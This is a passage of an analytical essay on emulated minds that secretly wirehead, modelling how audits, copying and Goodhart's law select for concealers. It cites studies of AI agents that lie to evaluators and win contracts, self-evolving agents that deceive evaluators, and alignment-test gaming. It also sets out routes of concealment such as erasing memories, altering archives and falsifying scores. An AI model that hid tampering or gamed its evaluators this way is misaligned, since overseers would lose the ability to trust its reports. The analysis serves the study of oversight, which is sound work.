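This lawyer's category depends on why she wireheads only in her leisure time. If she considers that time her own and would tell anyone who asked, she is a moderate tamperer. If she chose it because auditors inspect only working hours, she is a concealer. If her lineage has the habit because the firm deleted everyone who wireheaded at work, she is a mimic. The employer could get some idea of which she is by announcing that it will audit leisure time too, since a concealer would be the most likely to change her routine.

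A worker who erases her memory of tampering poses a different problem, because she denies it sincerely. Suppose a lawyer edits her reward on Monday, deletes her memory of doing so, and tells an auditor on Tuesday that she has never tampered. She believes what she says, so a perfect lie detector would clear her. Considered over both days, she is still a concealer, because she erased the memory in order to pass the audit. Tomasik describes something similar in people who join a cult because they expect its members to persuade them.

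The verdict is less clear for a copy made on Tuesday, because she starts with the altered reward and no memory of the edit, and she never decided to hide anything. If the edit keeps working, her employer could have a million workers with tampered rewards who all truthfully say they know of no tampering. Questioning them would not reveal it, but records might. Hanson estimates that ems can afford to archive a copy at least every five subjective minutes, and he expects courts to use these copies to clarify what somebody knew and intended. An auditor could compare Monday's archives or question a copy of the lawyer archived just before the erasure. To prevent this, the lawyer would have to alter the archive too.

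Erasure can also be unplanned. If some workers routinely forget episodes of tampering, and auditors delete the workers who remember and confess, the forgetful ones will remain as mimics.

### A blissful part and a working part

The fourth hard case comes from the same LessWrong discussion, where a reader asked what would stop ems from wireheading. Somebody answered that most of them wouldn't want to, just as most humans don't want to be drug addicts. Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a legal test that would allow others to kill any em that could not answer a simple question within a generous time limit, and give its hardware to the remaining ems. The commenter thought this could create selection pressure against wireheading.

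The commenter then suggested that an em could meet the test by splitting itself into two personalities, a larger one that gets the pleasure and a smaller one that answers the questions. The arrangement is unstable, because once the larger part stops responding, the smaller part could kill it and take its resources, or try to split again. The commenter concluded that either some part stays out of the bliss and keeps taking part in the world, or no such part remains and the law allows the whole system's death. A reply pointed out that the em needn't split, since a minimal question-answering program would be enough.

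A response-time test detects incapacity, which only the heaviest wireheading causes. All five lawyers with good records would answer in time. The question-answering program would fail if asked to draft a contract, so the test would mislead an employer less than it would a government that only wanted to know whether anyone was still responsive. The split em is a harder problem for an employer, because its smaller part might do excellent work.

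Running a blissful part alongside the working part might also be cheap. Hanson takes the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed. If the blissful part runs as fast as the working part, it doubles the hardware bill, and no such lineage could compete when wages are close to the cost of hardware. If it runs at a thousandth of the speed, it adds only about 0.1 percent, leaving storage aside, and competition would take a very long time to remove a lineage with so small a disadvantage. But the blissful part would then have only about 29 seconds of experience in an eight-hour day.

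The working part may well be a non-tamperer if considered alone, since its own reward still depends on its work. Whether the whole em counts as a concealer depends on what the employer knows. It is an open tamperer if it pays for its blissful half out of its wages and tells the employer, but a concealer if it secretly runs that half on the firm's hardware. In either case, the working part must care about the blissful half, or it will do what the commenter feared.

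According to the same comment, resisters might also gradually take over the world if 1 percent of people refused to wirehead, either for religious reasons or because they had programmed themselves to be unable to accept it. If wireheading reduced a lineage's copies by 10 percent per round, the resisters would grow from 1 percent to half of the population in about 44 rounds. With the 0.1 percent reduction from a slow blissful half, it would take about 4,600 rounds.

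### Why a concealer needs a future

Hiding takes effort, and it only makes sense for a worker who has something to lose. Consider a spur that starts work in the morning and knows that its employer will delete it eight hours later. Let *p* be the chance that, if it doesn't hide its tampering in a given hour, an auditor will catch it, and let *c* be what an hour of hiding costs it. *F* is the value it places on the rest of its own life, and *L* is the total value of the lives that other copies would lose if the employer withdrew their template. It counts their lives at a fraction *k* of its own. Then it has reason to hide if

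*p*(*F* + *kL*) > *c*

In an invented example, each remaining hour is worth 1, *p* is 10 percent and *c* is 0.5. A spur that cares only about itself hides in the morning, when eight hours remain, because 10 percent of eight is 0.8, which is more than 0.5. It stops hiding once fewer than five hours remain. In its last minutes it has no later reward to protect, so it will hide only if it cares about something that outlasts it.

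A spur may not have to care much about other copies to have reason to hide its tampering. Suppose the employer plans to run a million more copies from the same template for eight hours each, but would withdraw the template if it caught one of them tampering. If the spur values an hour of another copy's life a millionth as much as an hour of its own, *kL* is 8, and it has reason to hide its tampering until it is deleted. This assumes that the template's withdrawal depends on the spur's own conduct. If other copies are careless and the employer will find out anyway, hiding does not protect the future copies.

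Spurs might care about their lineages for several reasons. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity, rather than identity itself, matters in survival. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only a person's successors. A spur is more like a sibling to the other copies of its template, so the survey is weaker evidence about spurs. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as the loss of a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. A spur with that attitude might count the reward of surviving copies as its own.

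Values can make a copy willing to die, just as views about identity can. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects. He also argues that lineages would deliberately cultivate concern for fellow copies. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care equally about each other, and may train itself accordingly before copying.

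A spur that cares about its lineage may conceal its tampering, but it could protect the lineage more reliably by not tampering, and if hiding often fails, it should. Because loyalty to a lineage can lead to either behavior, an employer who tests for loyalty, as Shulman suggests, needs to find out whom the worker is loyal to.

Hanson thinks em society could manage with much less loyalty. Copies could agree before their creation to the terms of their lives, including that life ends when they can no longer pay for it. If he is right, many spurs may care little about other copies, and few will bother to hide anything near the end of their lives. Those that had refrained from tampering out of fear will also have lost their reason to refrain. An employer of such spurs should expect more tampering near the end, and more of it done openly.

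Some spurs do have a future. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em*, describes spurs who accept a working life as short as a few minutes in exchange for a long retirement at low speed. If the employer can cancel the retirement of a spur it catches tampering, a generous retirement deters tampering. It also gives any spur that tampers anyway a reason to hide it, which makes the remaining tamperers harder to find.

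The motive is probably strongest in a trainee who hopes to become a template. She may have a million successors, and even someone who cares only about her own future selves would include them. If she learns to hide her tampering while the firm is choosing a template, every copy of her starts work with that habit. A spur might then keep hiding its tampering out of habit, even with no future to protect and no thought for its lineage, until something prompted it to ask why. A mimic needs no motive at any stage, because audits selected it for appearing not to wirehead.

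## When concealment spreads: output, audits and copying in a simple model

To become common, concealers must not only pass audits but also keep up with workers who never tampered, who pass audits too and lose no output to wireheading. In a simple model with invented numbers, a firm employs three types of worker. In each round it audits everyone, deletes the workers who fail, and copies the rest in proportion to their scores. A worker's fitness is her score times her chance of passing the audit. The firm keeps its workforce the same size, so only relative fitness matters.

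| Worker | Score | Chance of surviving the audit | Fitness | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tamperer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 90% |
| Open tamperer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 9% |
| Concealer | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.9215 | 1% |

Auditors wrongly dismiss 2 percent of non-tamperers, and they catch half of the open tamperers but only 5 percent of the concealers. Wireheading reduces the output of both kinds of tamperer, but concealers lose less because they tamper less. The model does not include intentions, so a mimic with the same score and the same chance of passing an audit would do just as well as a concealer.

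### Which tamperers survive

If *C* and *N* are the shares of concealers and non-tamperers, then after *t* rounds

*C*<sub>t</sub>/*N*<sub>t</sub> = (*C*<sub>0</sub>/*N*<sub>0</sub>) × (0.9215/0.98)<sup>t</sup>

The last bracket is about 0.94, so concealers decline by 6 percent relative to non-tamperers in every round, while open tamperers decline by 52 percent. Open tamperers outnumber concealers nine to one at the start, but concealers outnumber them after four rounds and make up 99 percent of the remaining tamperers after ten. By round 50 the open tamperers are gone, and concealers are only about 0.05 percent of all workers, or some 500 in a workforce of a million.

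Without audits, fitness would equal the score. After 50 rounds, tamperers would make up about 1 percent of the workforce, and three quarters of them would be open. With audits there are roughly a twentieth as many tamperers, but nearly all of them are hidden, the kind auditors are worst at finding.

Suppose the concealers now tamper with the score as well as their private reward, so that the firm credits them with 1.07 while their real output stays at 0.97. Their fitness becomes 1.07 × 0.95 = 1.0165, 3.7 percent above that of non-tamperers.

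| Rounds | Concealers among tamperers (score 0.97) | Concealers among all workers (score 0.97) | Concealers among all workers (score 1.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 0.05% | 6.5% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.002% | 30% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | under 0.001% | 94% |

Concealers overtake non-tamperers after about 123 rounds, which is ten years if the firm copies once a month. Audits can make concealers the typical tamperer without any help, but concealers displace honest workers only if tampering or hiding brings them a net gain. With *S* for score and *P* for the chance of surviving the audit, they gain ground when

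*S*<sub>concealer</sub> × *P*<sub>concealer</sub> > *S*<sub>non-tamperer</sub> × *P*<sub>non-tamperer</sub>

With these audits, a concealer needs a score above 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032.

Concealment needs a net gain to spread, a condition that is easy to miss. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued informally that deception would spread among AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between successive generations, and different rates of copying, and he expects AI systems to have all three. People can adopt a system that only appears useful. In a large population, they are also less likely to switch off the few systems that can hide bad behaviour, so the ability to hide it becomes more common. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's emissions software, which changed how the engine ran during a test.

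The argument about switching systems off compares hidden offenders with visible ones. In the model, auditors delete far fewer concealers than open tamperers, but slightly more concealers than honest workers. Concealers also do slightly less work than honest workers, so they still decline. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks describes a possible advantage of concealment. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, and will do better whenever a profitable violation would go unnoticed.

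### Where a net gain could come from

Concealers could gain an advantage most directly by falsifying the score, but wrongful dismissals of non-tamperers could also give them one. In the original model, concealers who passed every audit would still have a fitness of 0.97, just below the non-tamperers' 0.98. But if auditors wrongly dismissed more than 3 percent of non-tamperers, these concealers would take over without falsifying anything. Concealers also have a reason to study what auditors look for, which honest workers mostly lack. An employer who reacts to suspicion by dismissing everyone who seems unusually content could therefore make concealment more common.

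The edit might also improve the work. A lawyer who has made herself enjoy drafting dull clauses may draft more of them. If her real output rose more than 3.2 percent above a non-tamperer's, concealers would spread. While the improvement lasted, her employer's main objection might be that it hadn't been told about the edit.

Honest workers may also have to spend effort that concealers avoid. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines AI agents that produce modified versions of themselves and keep those that score well in evaluations. It argues that selection improves the ability to deceive evaluators just as it improves any other ability, so the gap between behaviour under evaluation and behaviour in use widens over the generations, even without an adversary. According to the paper, this requires only a fitness function that penalises the extra effort that safe behaviour takes.

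The three-type model supports this claim, but the claim depends on the overhead. Selection for better hiding can raise the concealers' fitness only to 0.97, which is below the non-tamperers' 0.98. If following the rules lowered the non-tamperers' scores by 2 percent, their fitness would fall to 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, and perfect concealers would beat them. The overhead would have to be about 6 percent for concealers who still fail 5 percent of audits to beat the non-tamperers.

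Skill at deceiving auditors might also help a worker win customers. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' public statements, without seeing their real abilities. Each agent then reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview made more false claims and its win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56.

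Lying more did not by itself help the agents win. Before they revised their instructions, permission to deceive raised the density of false claims in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but none of the six models won more than 12 percent of the time. Ying and colleagues attribute Qwen's later success to more coherent lies. They call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which usually means that rare alternatives can't displace it, but a single revision without any copying can't establish that. Their arena also had no penalty for lying, because the auditor, which had access to the truth, counted false claims but had no influence on who won. In the model's terms, every agent survived the audit, so deception only had to raise the score to succeed.

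### Fresh tampering

So far, every tamperer in the model has descended from another tamperer. If workers also take it up after copying, the share of tamperers again settles at roughly *u*/*s*, the rate of new cases divided by the selective disadvantage. Return the concealers' score to 0.97, and suppose that in each round one non-tamperer in a thousand becomes an open tamperer and another one in a thousand becomes a concealer. Then

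- concealers settle at about 0.001/0.060, or 1.7 percent of the workforce
- open tamperers settle at about 0.001/0.515, or 0.2 percent.

Workers take up the two habits equally often, but the audits leave nearly nine concealers for every open tamperer. If the firm deleted every worker and restarted from a clean template, concealers would be halfway back to 1.7 percent in about 11 rounds.

Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. J. B. S. Haldane developed the theory a century ago, as *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects* recounts. The classic theory also predicts that harmful variants will be much more common when they are recessive, because selection then acts on them only in individuals who inherit two copies. Similarly, concealers persist because audits rarely expose them. *Gametic selection favours polyandry and selfing* gives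 the ratio as an approximation for weak selection and very rare mutation. Selection against open tamperers in the model is strong, but an exact calculation gives the same percentages to one decimal place.

Haldane also found that harsher selection does not raise average fitness at the balance. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* states the principle for populations that reproduce without sex, as copied workers do. Average fitness falls short of the best type's fitness by the rate of new harmful mutations, however unfit the mutants are. In the model the shortfall is 0.2 percent whether auditors catch few tamperers or nearly all of them. Harsher audits leave fewer tamperers, but each one has lower fitness, and the two effects cancel out. Harsher audits can still reduce the employer's losses, because tamperers may do damage that no score records, and this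 damage falls when there are fewer of them.

### When an audit pays for itself

An employer who pays for audits will want to know how much tampering would justify the expense. Suppose an audit costs *c*, catches a tamperer with probability *D*, and averts a loss of *L* when it does. If *q* is the share of tamperers among the workers it covers, the audit pays when

*q* > *c*/(*D* × *L*)

If the audit costs 1 and a catch averts a loss of 50, the threshold is 4 percent when auditors catch half of the tamperers. When they catch only 5 percent, it is 40 percent. An audit can therefore pay for itself against open tampering and stop paying once the remaining tamperers are concealers, although each of them may do just as much harm. (Repeated audits of copies might raise *D*, at a price.)

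At the balance in the last example, an audit costing 1 has an expected return of only about 0.09, so a manager who judges audits by what they catch would cancel them. But without audits, tamperers would gradually rise from 1.9 percent of the workforce to about 5.3 percent. If each tamperer who stays at work costs the firm 50 per round, regular audits save about 1.8 per worker per round. This is more than the audits cost, provided that replacing a wrongly dismissed worker costs less than about 40. The return on a single audit leaves out the future copies that catching a tamperer prevents. The manager would report the savings from cancelling audits long before the extra losses had built up, which would take dozens of rounds.

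The economics of crime has a similar trade-off. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He looks for the policy that minimises the combined cost of offences, policing and punishment. Because catching offenders is expensive, the best policy usually leaves some offences undeterred. It may also rely on harsher punishment instead of more detection. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected loss, so they equally deter people who are indifferent to risk, but the 1 percent chance takes less policing.

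Harsher penalties don't substitute for detection when an employer relies on selection. An audit that catches 1 percent of tamperers removes only that 1 percent, however severe the penalty, unless the firm also deletes their relatives. A mimic that doesn't know about the penalty won't respond to it. An employer who relies on selection therefore has to pay for detection, while one who relies on fear can spend less on it. Even that saving is limited, since Becker reports that human offenders generally seem to respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment.

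Fear can also lead workers to hide their tampering. Suppose a worker gains 10 from tampering and can hide it at a cost of 2, which cuts her chance of detection from 50 percent to 5 percent. If the penalty is below about 4, she tampers openly. If it is between about 4 and 160, she tampers and hides it. If it is above 160, she doesn't tamper.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added this kind of avoidance to the economic model of enforcement and found that the highest possible fines are then not necessarily best, because avoidance is itself costly. Punishing the hiding separately may not help much. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that such penalties discourage hiding but also give people who still hide something a reason to put more effort into concealing that they hid it. He expects better results from designing investigations to make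 hiding less effective, for example by taking advantage of how unstable agreements are between people who are hiding something together.

In the model, a mid-range penalty could leave the firm worse off than no penalty. If everyone who would have started tampering openly concealed it instead, new concealers would appear at a rate of 0.002 per round, and their share of the workforce would settle at about 3.4 percent. Before the penalty, open and concealed tamperers together made up 1.9 percent. The penalty would still be worthwhile if it deterred enough workers from tampering at all, which depends on how many have little to gain from tampering.

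### Selection and transmission in one equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the effect of copying some workers more than others from the effect of changes in the workers themselves. Let *z* be any measurable trait, *f* fitness, and a bar an average over the population. From one round to the next,

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + *E*<sub>copies</sub>(*z*′ − *z*)

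The covariance is positive if workers with more of the trait get more copies. In the second term, *z*′ is the trait in a copy and *z* is the trait in its parent. The average counts each parent once for every copy. This term is zero if copying is exact and no worker changes afterwards.

Suppose *z* is 1 for concealers and 0 for everyone else in the first round of the original model with fresh tampering. The covariance term lowers the concealers' share by 0.013 percentage points, and the second term raises it by 0.094. Concealers therefore grow from 1 percent to about 1.08 percent of the workforce even though selection acts against them. An employer who saw only the rising share might wrongly conclude that selection favored concealment.

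The equation also applies to real output, which the employer presumably cares about most. In one version, concealers have a score of 1.07 but a real output of 0.97, and there is no fresh tampering. Fitness and real output covary positively in the first round because audits remove open tamperers, who do the least work. Average real output rises from 0.995 to nearly 1.000 by about the eighth round. By then hardly any open tamperers are left, so the covariance turns negative and output starts to fall as concealers replace non-tamperers. It drops below its starting level after about 78 rounds and reaches 0.972 after 200, by which time the average score has risen to 1.066. If rounds were monthly and the employer checked real output only during the first year, the arrangement would look successful because output would still be above its starting level.

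Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, ran a more elaborate experiment of this kind. Each simulated AI model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a true value to the world and a signal that counted toward the model's score on an alignment test. Only the signal affected copying. After selection, the average true value was close to zero (−0.03) when signal and value were uncorrelated and 0.40 when they were perfectly correlated. Average fitness on the test was about the same in both cases, so the test results did not reveal the difference. The share of deceptive beliefs, meaning harmful ones with a positive signal, ended at 35 percent with no correlation and at zero with perfect correlation.

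Selecting more strongly on the same test changed how quickly a population settled but had little effect on its final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed at about 19 to 21 percent. Similarly, in the three-type model, if the firm copies top scorers more aggressively without changing which type is fittest, that type takes over sooner.

In another of Eicher's simulations, beliefs came from three clusters, and the deceptive and benign clusters had equally strong signals on average. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, 32 percent of the surviving beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures probably overstates the growth, because the final count includes any belief with negative value and a positive signal, and some of those would have come from the neutral cluster. But selection also removed neutral beliefs with weak signals, and deceptive beliefs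 could replace them as easily as benign ones could. The deceptive beliefs resemble mimics more than concealers, since nobody in the simulation intends anything.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Gradually improving the evaluator's ability to detect true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also reduced fitness on the test. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value when used alone. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss of fitness. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three were necessary. Mutation may have helped by supplying benign beliefs that the initial population lacked. If so, a firm that copies from only a few templates would have less chance of finding a worker who is both honest and highly productive.

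### Workers that design their successors

If copying is exact, the Price equation implies that average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the average, so it never falls. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved a version of this in 1930. Self-modifying workers don't fit the assumption of exact copying, and AI systems that design whole new systems fit it even less.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the more extreme case, in which programs design their own successors. Humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Because a single redesign may produce a program that has little in common with its parent, Harris replaces the small, roughly reversible mutations of biology with an infinite tree of possible designs. Each program's branches lead to the successors it might design,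 each with some probability, and no path leads back to an earlier design.

Average fitness can fall on such a tree. In the simplest example, the tree has no branches, because each program designs exactly one successor, slightly less fit than itself. A program's long-run success depends on its descendants, and Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.4 has an ordinary mean of 1.2 but a geometric mean of about 0.89, so it eventually loses to one that stays at 1. If an employer copied the alternating lineage when its average fitness was 2, that average would fall to 0.4 in the next generation.

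To guarantee progress, Harris adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η > 0 of producing a locked copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and only ever produces more copies like itself. Good designs can then no longer disappear through bad redesign, because locked copies of them remain. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that reachable designs attain or approach.

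An employer who keeps archived templates and regularly copies from them nearly meets this condition. But locking protects whichever type is fittest. In the original three-type model, it would keep fresh tampering from gradually reducing the number of non-tamperers, but once concealers score 1.07, it would protect the concealers instead.

### Selection for capability and deception together

Harris then considers programs that differ in both capability and how they deceive human evaluators. Fitness is the sum of the contributions from capability and deception, and the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum. Suppose drafting skill can earn a lawyer up to 80 points and misleading her reviewers up to 20. A lawyer needs the maximum of both to score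 100, so if the lawyers' average score approaches 100, their average on each must approach its maximum.

The result doesn't depend much on the contributions being added. In the three-type model, score and survival multiply, and the fittest possible worker would still have the highest score and the highest survival. The result holds as long as improving either one raises fitness whatever the level of the other, and every combination is possible. But if audits make every deceptive strategy lose more copies than it gains, the greatest contribution from deception is zero, and selection favours workers who don't deceive.

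Independence is a much stronger assumption. Hiding takes effort that could have gone into the job, and wireheading may weaken the motive to do it. Suppose that giving up *x* points of real work lets a lawyer gain 6√*x* points through deception. Her score is then

100 − *x* + 6√*x*

which is highest at *x* = 9, where she does 91 points of real work and scores 109. Selection would favour this compromise, with neither capability nor deception at its maximum. If each point given up gained her only half a point through deception, the best strategy would be complete honesty. A trade-off can therefore limit deception or eliminate it, depending on how much the first bit of deception gains.

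The abilities could also reinforce each other. A lawyer who is good at anticipating how a judge will read a clause may also be good at anticipating how an auditor will read her behaviour. Selecting for drafting skill would then produce better concealers even if concealment itself did not lead to more copies. Copying from a few templates can also link traits by accident. On Harris's tree, every combination of reachable traits eventually appears, but a firm with ten candidates may find that its best drafter also wireheads, and whether the firm copies her may depend on noise in the scores.

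Harris's theorem shows where fitness ends up but not how long that takes. In the three-type model, concealers with a 3.7 percent advantage needed 123 rounds to catch up with non-tamperers, enough time for an employer to change the audits many times. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and any response to what humans do. Workers who taught each other to conceal tampering could spread the practice faster than copying alone would, while employers who learned from past failures might slow it.

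Even when fitness converges as the theorem predicts, rare exceptions may matter. Harris shows that the population's expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness of programs at the highest fitness, provided that average usefulness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. But if a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be catastrophic even though fitness converged. Five hundred concealers among a million contract lawyers would probably lose their employer some business, while the same number among a million power grid operators might be much more serious.

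Harris's suggested remedy is to choose which systems to copy by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Misleading a person would then earn no extra copies. He accepts that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the measure, would continue. In the three-type model, a concealer might get her score of 1.07 by charming a reviewer or by altering a record. Under an objective criterion, charm would no longer raise her score, but altering a record still could.

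Automating the judgement does not necessarily make it objective. The client in Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment was a language model, and it awarded contracts to deceptive bidders. The criterion has to be one that a worker can't meet through persuasion, such as whether a program gives the right output on inputs the worker hasn't seen. An employer who adopted such a criterion would still have reason to audit. If the employer dropped audits because they involve human judgement, tamperers in the model would again rise to about 5.3 percent of the workforce. Many jobs have no quick objective test. The best test for a contract lawyer might be how her clauses hold up in court, but that could take years to find out, and by then her employer would have copied her many times.

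## Goodhart's law in choosing whom to copy

An employer who cannot wait years for a court to test a lawyer's clauses has to choose templates by a quicker measure, such as the share of the lawyer's contracts that a reviewer approves. Any such measure is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people use it to make choices. The economist Charles Goodhart described the law in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. The best-known version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good one when people adopt it as a target. Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because choosing templates by a targeted score is usually still better than choosing at random. How much less useful the score becomes depends on why it diverges from the quality of the work.

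*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is unavoidable because no score matches quality exactly. A candidate with a very high score usually has high quality and also something else that raised the score, such as luck or a knack for pleasing reviewers.

In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds among ordinary candidates fails among unusual ones. Lawyers who enjoy drafting probably draft better, so an employer might reasonably count job satisfaction in a candidate's favour. But the most satisfied of 10,000 candidates may well be a wireheader.

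In the causal mechanism, the employer itself interferes with the trait it uses to detect wireheading. For example, an employer might notice that wireheaders have unusually steady moods and make its template's moods vary more. The copies would then have moods like those of non-wireheaders, but they would wirehead as much as before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning.

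The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose goals differ from the employer's. A lawyer who knows how the firm calculates her score can work on raising the score instead of on the contracts. In a subtler version, which Manheim and Garrabrant link to Campbell's law, nobody falsifies anything. A lineage that decides which of its members apply for a job could put forward those who are both charming and fond of wireheading. The two traits may be unrelated in the lineage as a whole, but they are correlated among the applicants. If charm raises the score, an employer who picks the highest scorers also selects for wireheading.

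Only the adversarial mechanism requires a worker or lineage with its own aims, and even then it need not involve deceit. For example, a lawyer who openly splits one contract into three exploits a count of contracts without deceiving anyone. The regressional and extremal mechanisms can affect candidates who don't know about the score, and the causal mechanism can affect copies that have done nothing. An employer can therefore end up with a workforce of mimics even if none of them is a concealer. Keeping the score secret makes it harder for workers to aim at it, but doesn't protect against the regressional mechanism.

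### The best of ten thousand templates

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let a candidate's score *M* be the sum of her true quality *Q* and her gaming *X*:

*M* = *Q* + *X*

Gaming here means any habit that raises the score without improving the work, including tampering with the score. Both quantities are measured from the average candidate, so zero gaming means an average amount. Assume that they are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The score then has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. Quality supplies 1/1.25, or four fifths, of the variance, so on average it also accounts for four fifths of a candidate's distance from the average score:

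*E*(*Q* | *M*) = 0.8*M* and *E*(*X* | *M*) = 0.2*M*

An employer now tests 10,000 candidates and picks the highest scorer. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution at about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, on average. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.86. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the winner's expected score is 3.85 × 1.12, or about 4.3, of which 3.4 is quality and 0.86 is gaming.

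Gaming has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so 0.86 is 1.7 standard deviations above average, higher than about 96 percent of candidates. If the firm makes a million copies of this template, they will all game this much. In a workforce hired at random, gaming would average zero and take different forms, so a client who compared two lawyers' drafts might notice something odd. Comparing drafts from copies of one lawyer wouldn't reveal the gaming, because they all use the same tricks.

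Repeating the test on the copies would reveal the problem only if the winner had been lucky. The copies would not share her luck, so they would average 3.4 and the employer would see the drop. If the extra 0.86 comes from a habit, the copies inherit it and also score 4.3.

A dispute about ranking AI models concerned this kind of luck. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and critics objected that developers could test many versions before release and keep the best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the resulting boost at around 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On the usual rating scale, 11 points means winning about 51.6 percent of comparisons instead of 50. LMArena was defending its own product, but it is right that new votes correct scores inflated by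 luck. They would not correct the score of a model that voters consistently like for bad reasons.

LMArena also argues that testing helps developers find their best models, and an employer could say the same about templates. A score that stays correlated with quality still improves the workforce, and the numbers above support this:

| How the firm picks one of 10,000 | Expected quality | Expected gaming |
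|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By score | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| By true quality, if it could see it | 3.85 | 0 |

Choosing by score raises quality four times as much as it raises gaming, or twice as much when each is measured in its own standard deviations. The firm gets 89 percent of the gain in quality that a perfect test would have given it. For gaming to cancel that gain, a point of gaming would have to do four times as much harm as a point of quality does good. That seems unlikely if the lawyer games the score by charming her reviewers, but more plausible if she does it by hiding defects that will surface in every contract at once.

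With normal distributions, the winner's expected quality is 3.85 times the correlation between score and quality (0.89 here). Even a poor test with a correlation of 0.3 would select a template 1.2 standard deviations better than average.

The highest-scoring candidate may still not be the best. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a score with a correlation of 0.89 picks out the best candidate only about half the time in a pool of fewer than 60, and less often in larger pools. The score is also less informative among finalists, with the correlation falling to 0.53 within the top 1 percent and 0.42 within the top 0.01 percent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this correlation eventually reaches zero in the normal case, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak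 and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this benign, because quality keeps rising with the score even as the correlation disappears.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that quality and gaming are independent. If more capable lawyers are also better at gaming (a correlation of 0.4), their formulas imply that the winner's quality rises slightly to 3.6 and her gaming rises to 1.35. If more capable lawyers game less (a correlation of −0.4), her quality is 3.3 and her gaming is only 0.2. Quality improves in both cases, as it always does when both quantities are normally distributed and quality varies more than gaming.

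Selection can backfire if gaming varies more. Suppose its standard deviation is 2 and its correlation with quality is −0.75, so worse lawyers tend to game more. The highest scorer's expected quality is then −1.4, well below that of a random candidate. But the score would be negatively correlated with quality across the whole pool, which an employer could discover by checking a random sample of workers.

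### When a few workers can game without limit

This kind of check can fail badly if gaming has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, the largest of 10,000 draws from a standard log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail, averages 49.7, compared with 3.85 for a standard normal distribution.

If gaming has a log-normal distribution with the same variance of 0.25, the score's correlation with quality is still 0.89. But the most extreme gamer among 10,000 candidates is now about 11 points above average in gaming, while the best lawyer is still only 3.85 points above average in quality. The highest scorer is usually the most extreme gamer, so the highest scorer's expected quality falls from 3.4 to about 0.5. An employer who instead picked someone at random from the top 4 percent would get an expected quality of about 1.6.

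*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for cases where quality and error (in this case, gaming) are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail. As an employer raises the score it requires, the expected quality of the workers who qualify falls back to the average of the whole pool. "Catastrophic" here means that the chosen workers end up no better or worse, on average, than workers picked at random. If the tail of the error instead falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no ceiling.

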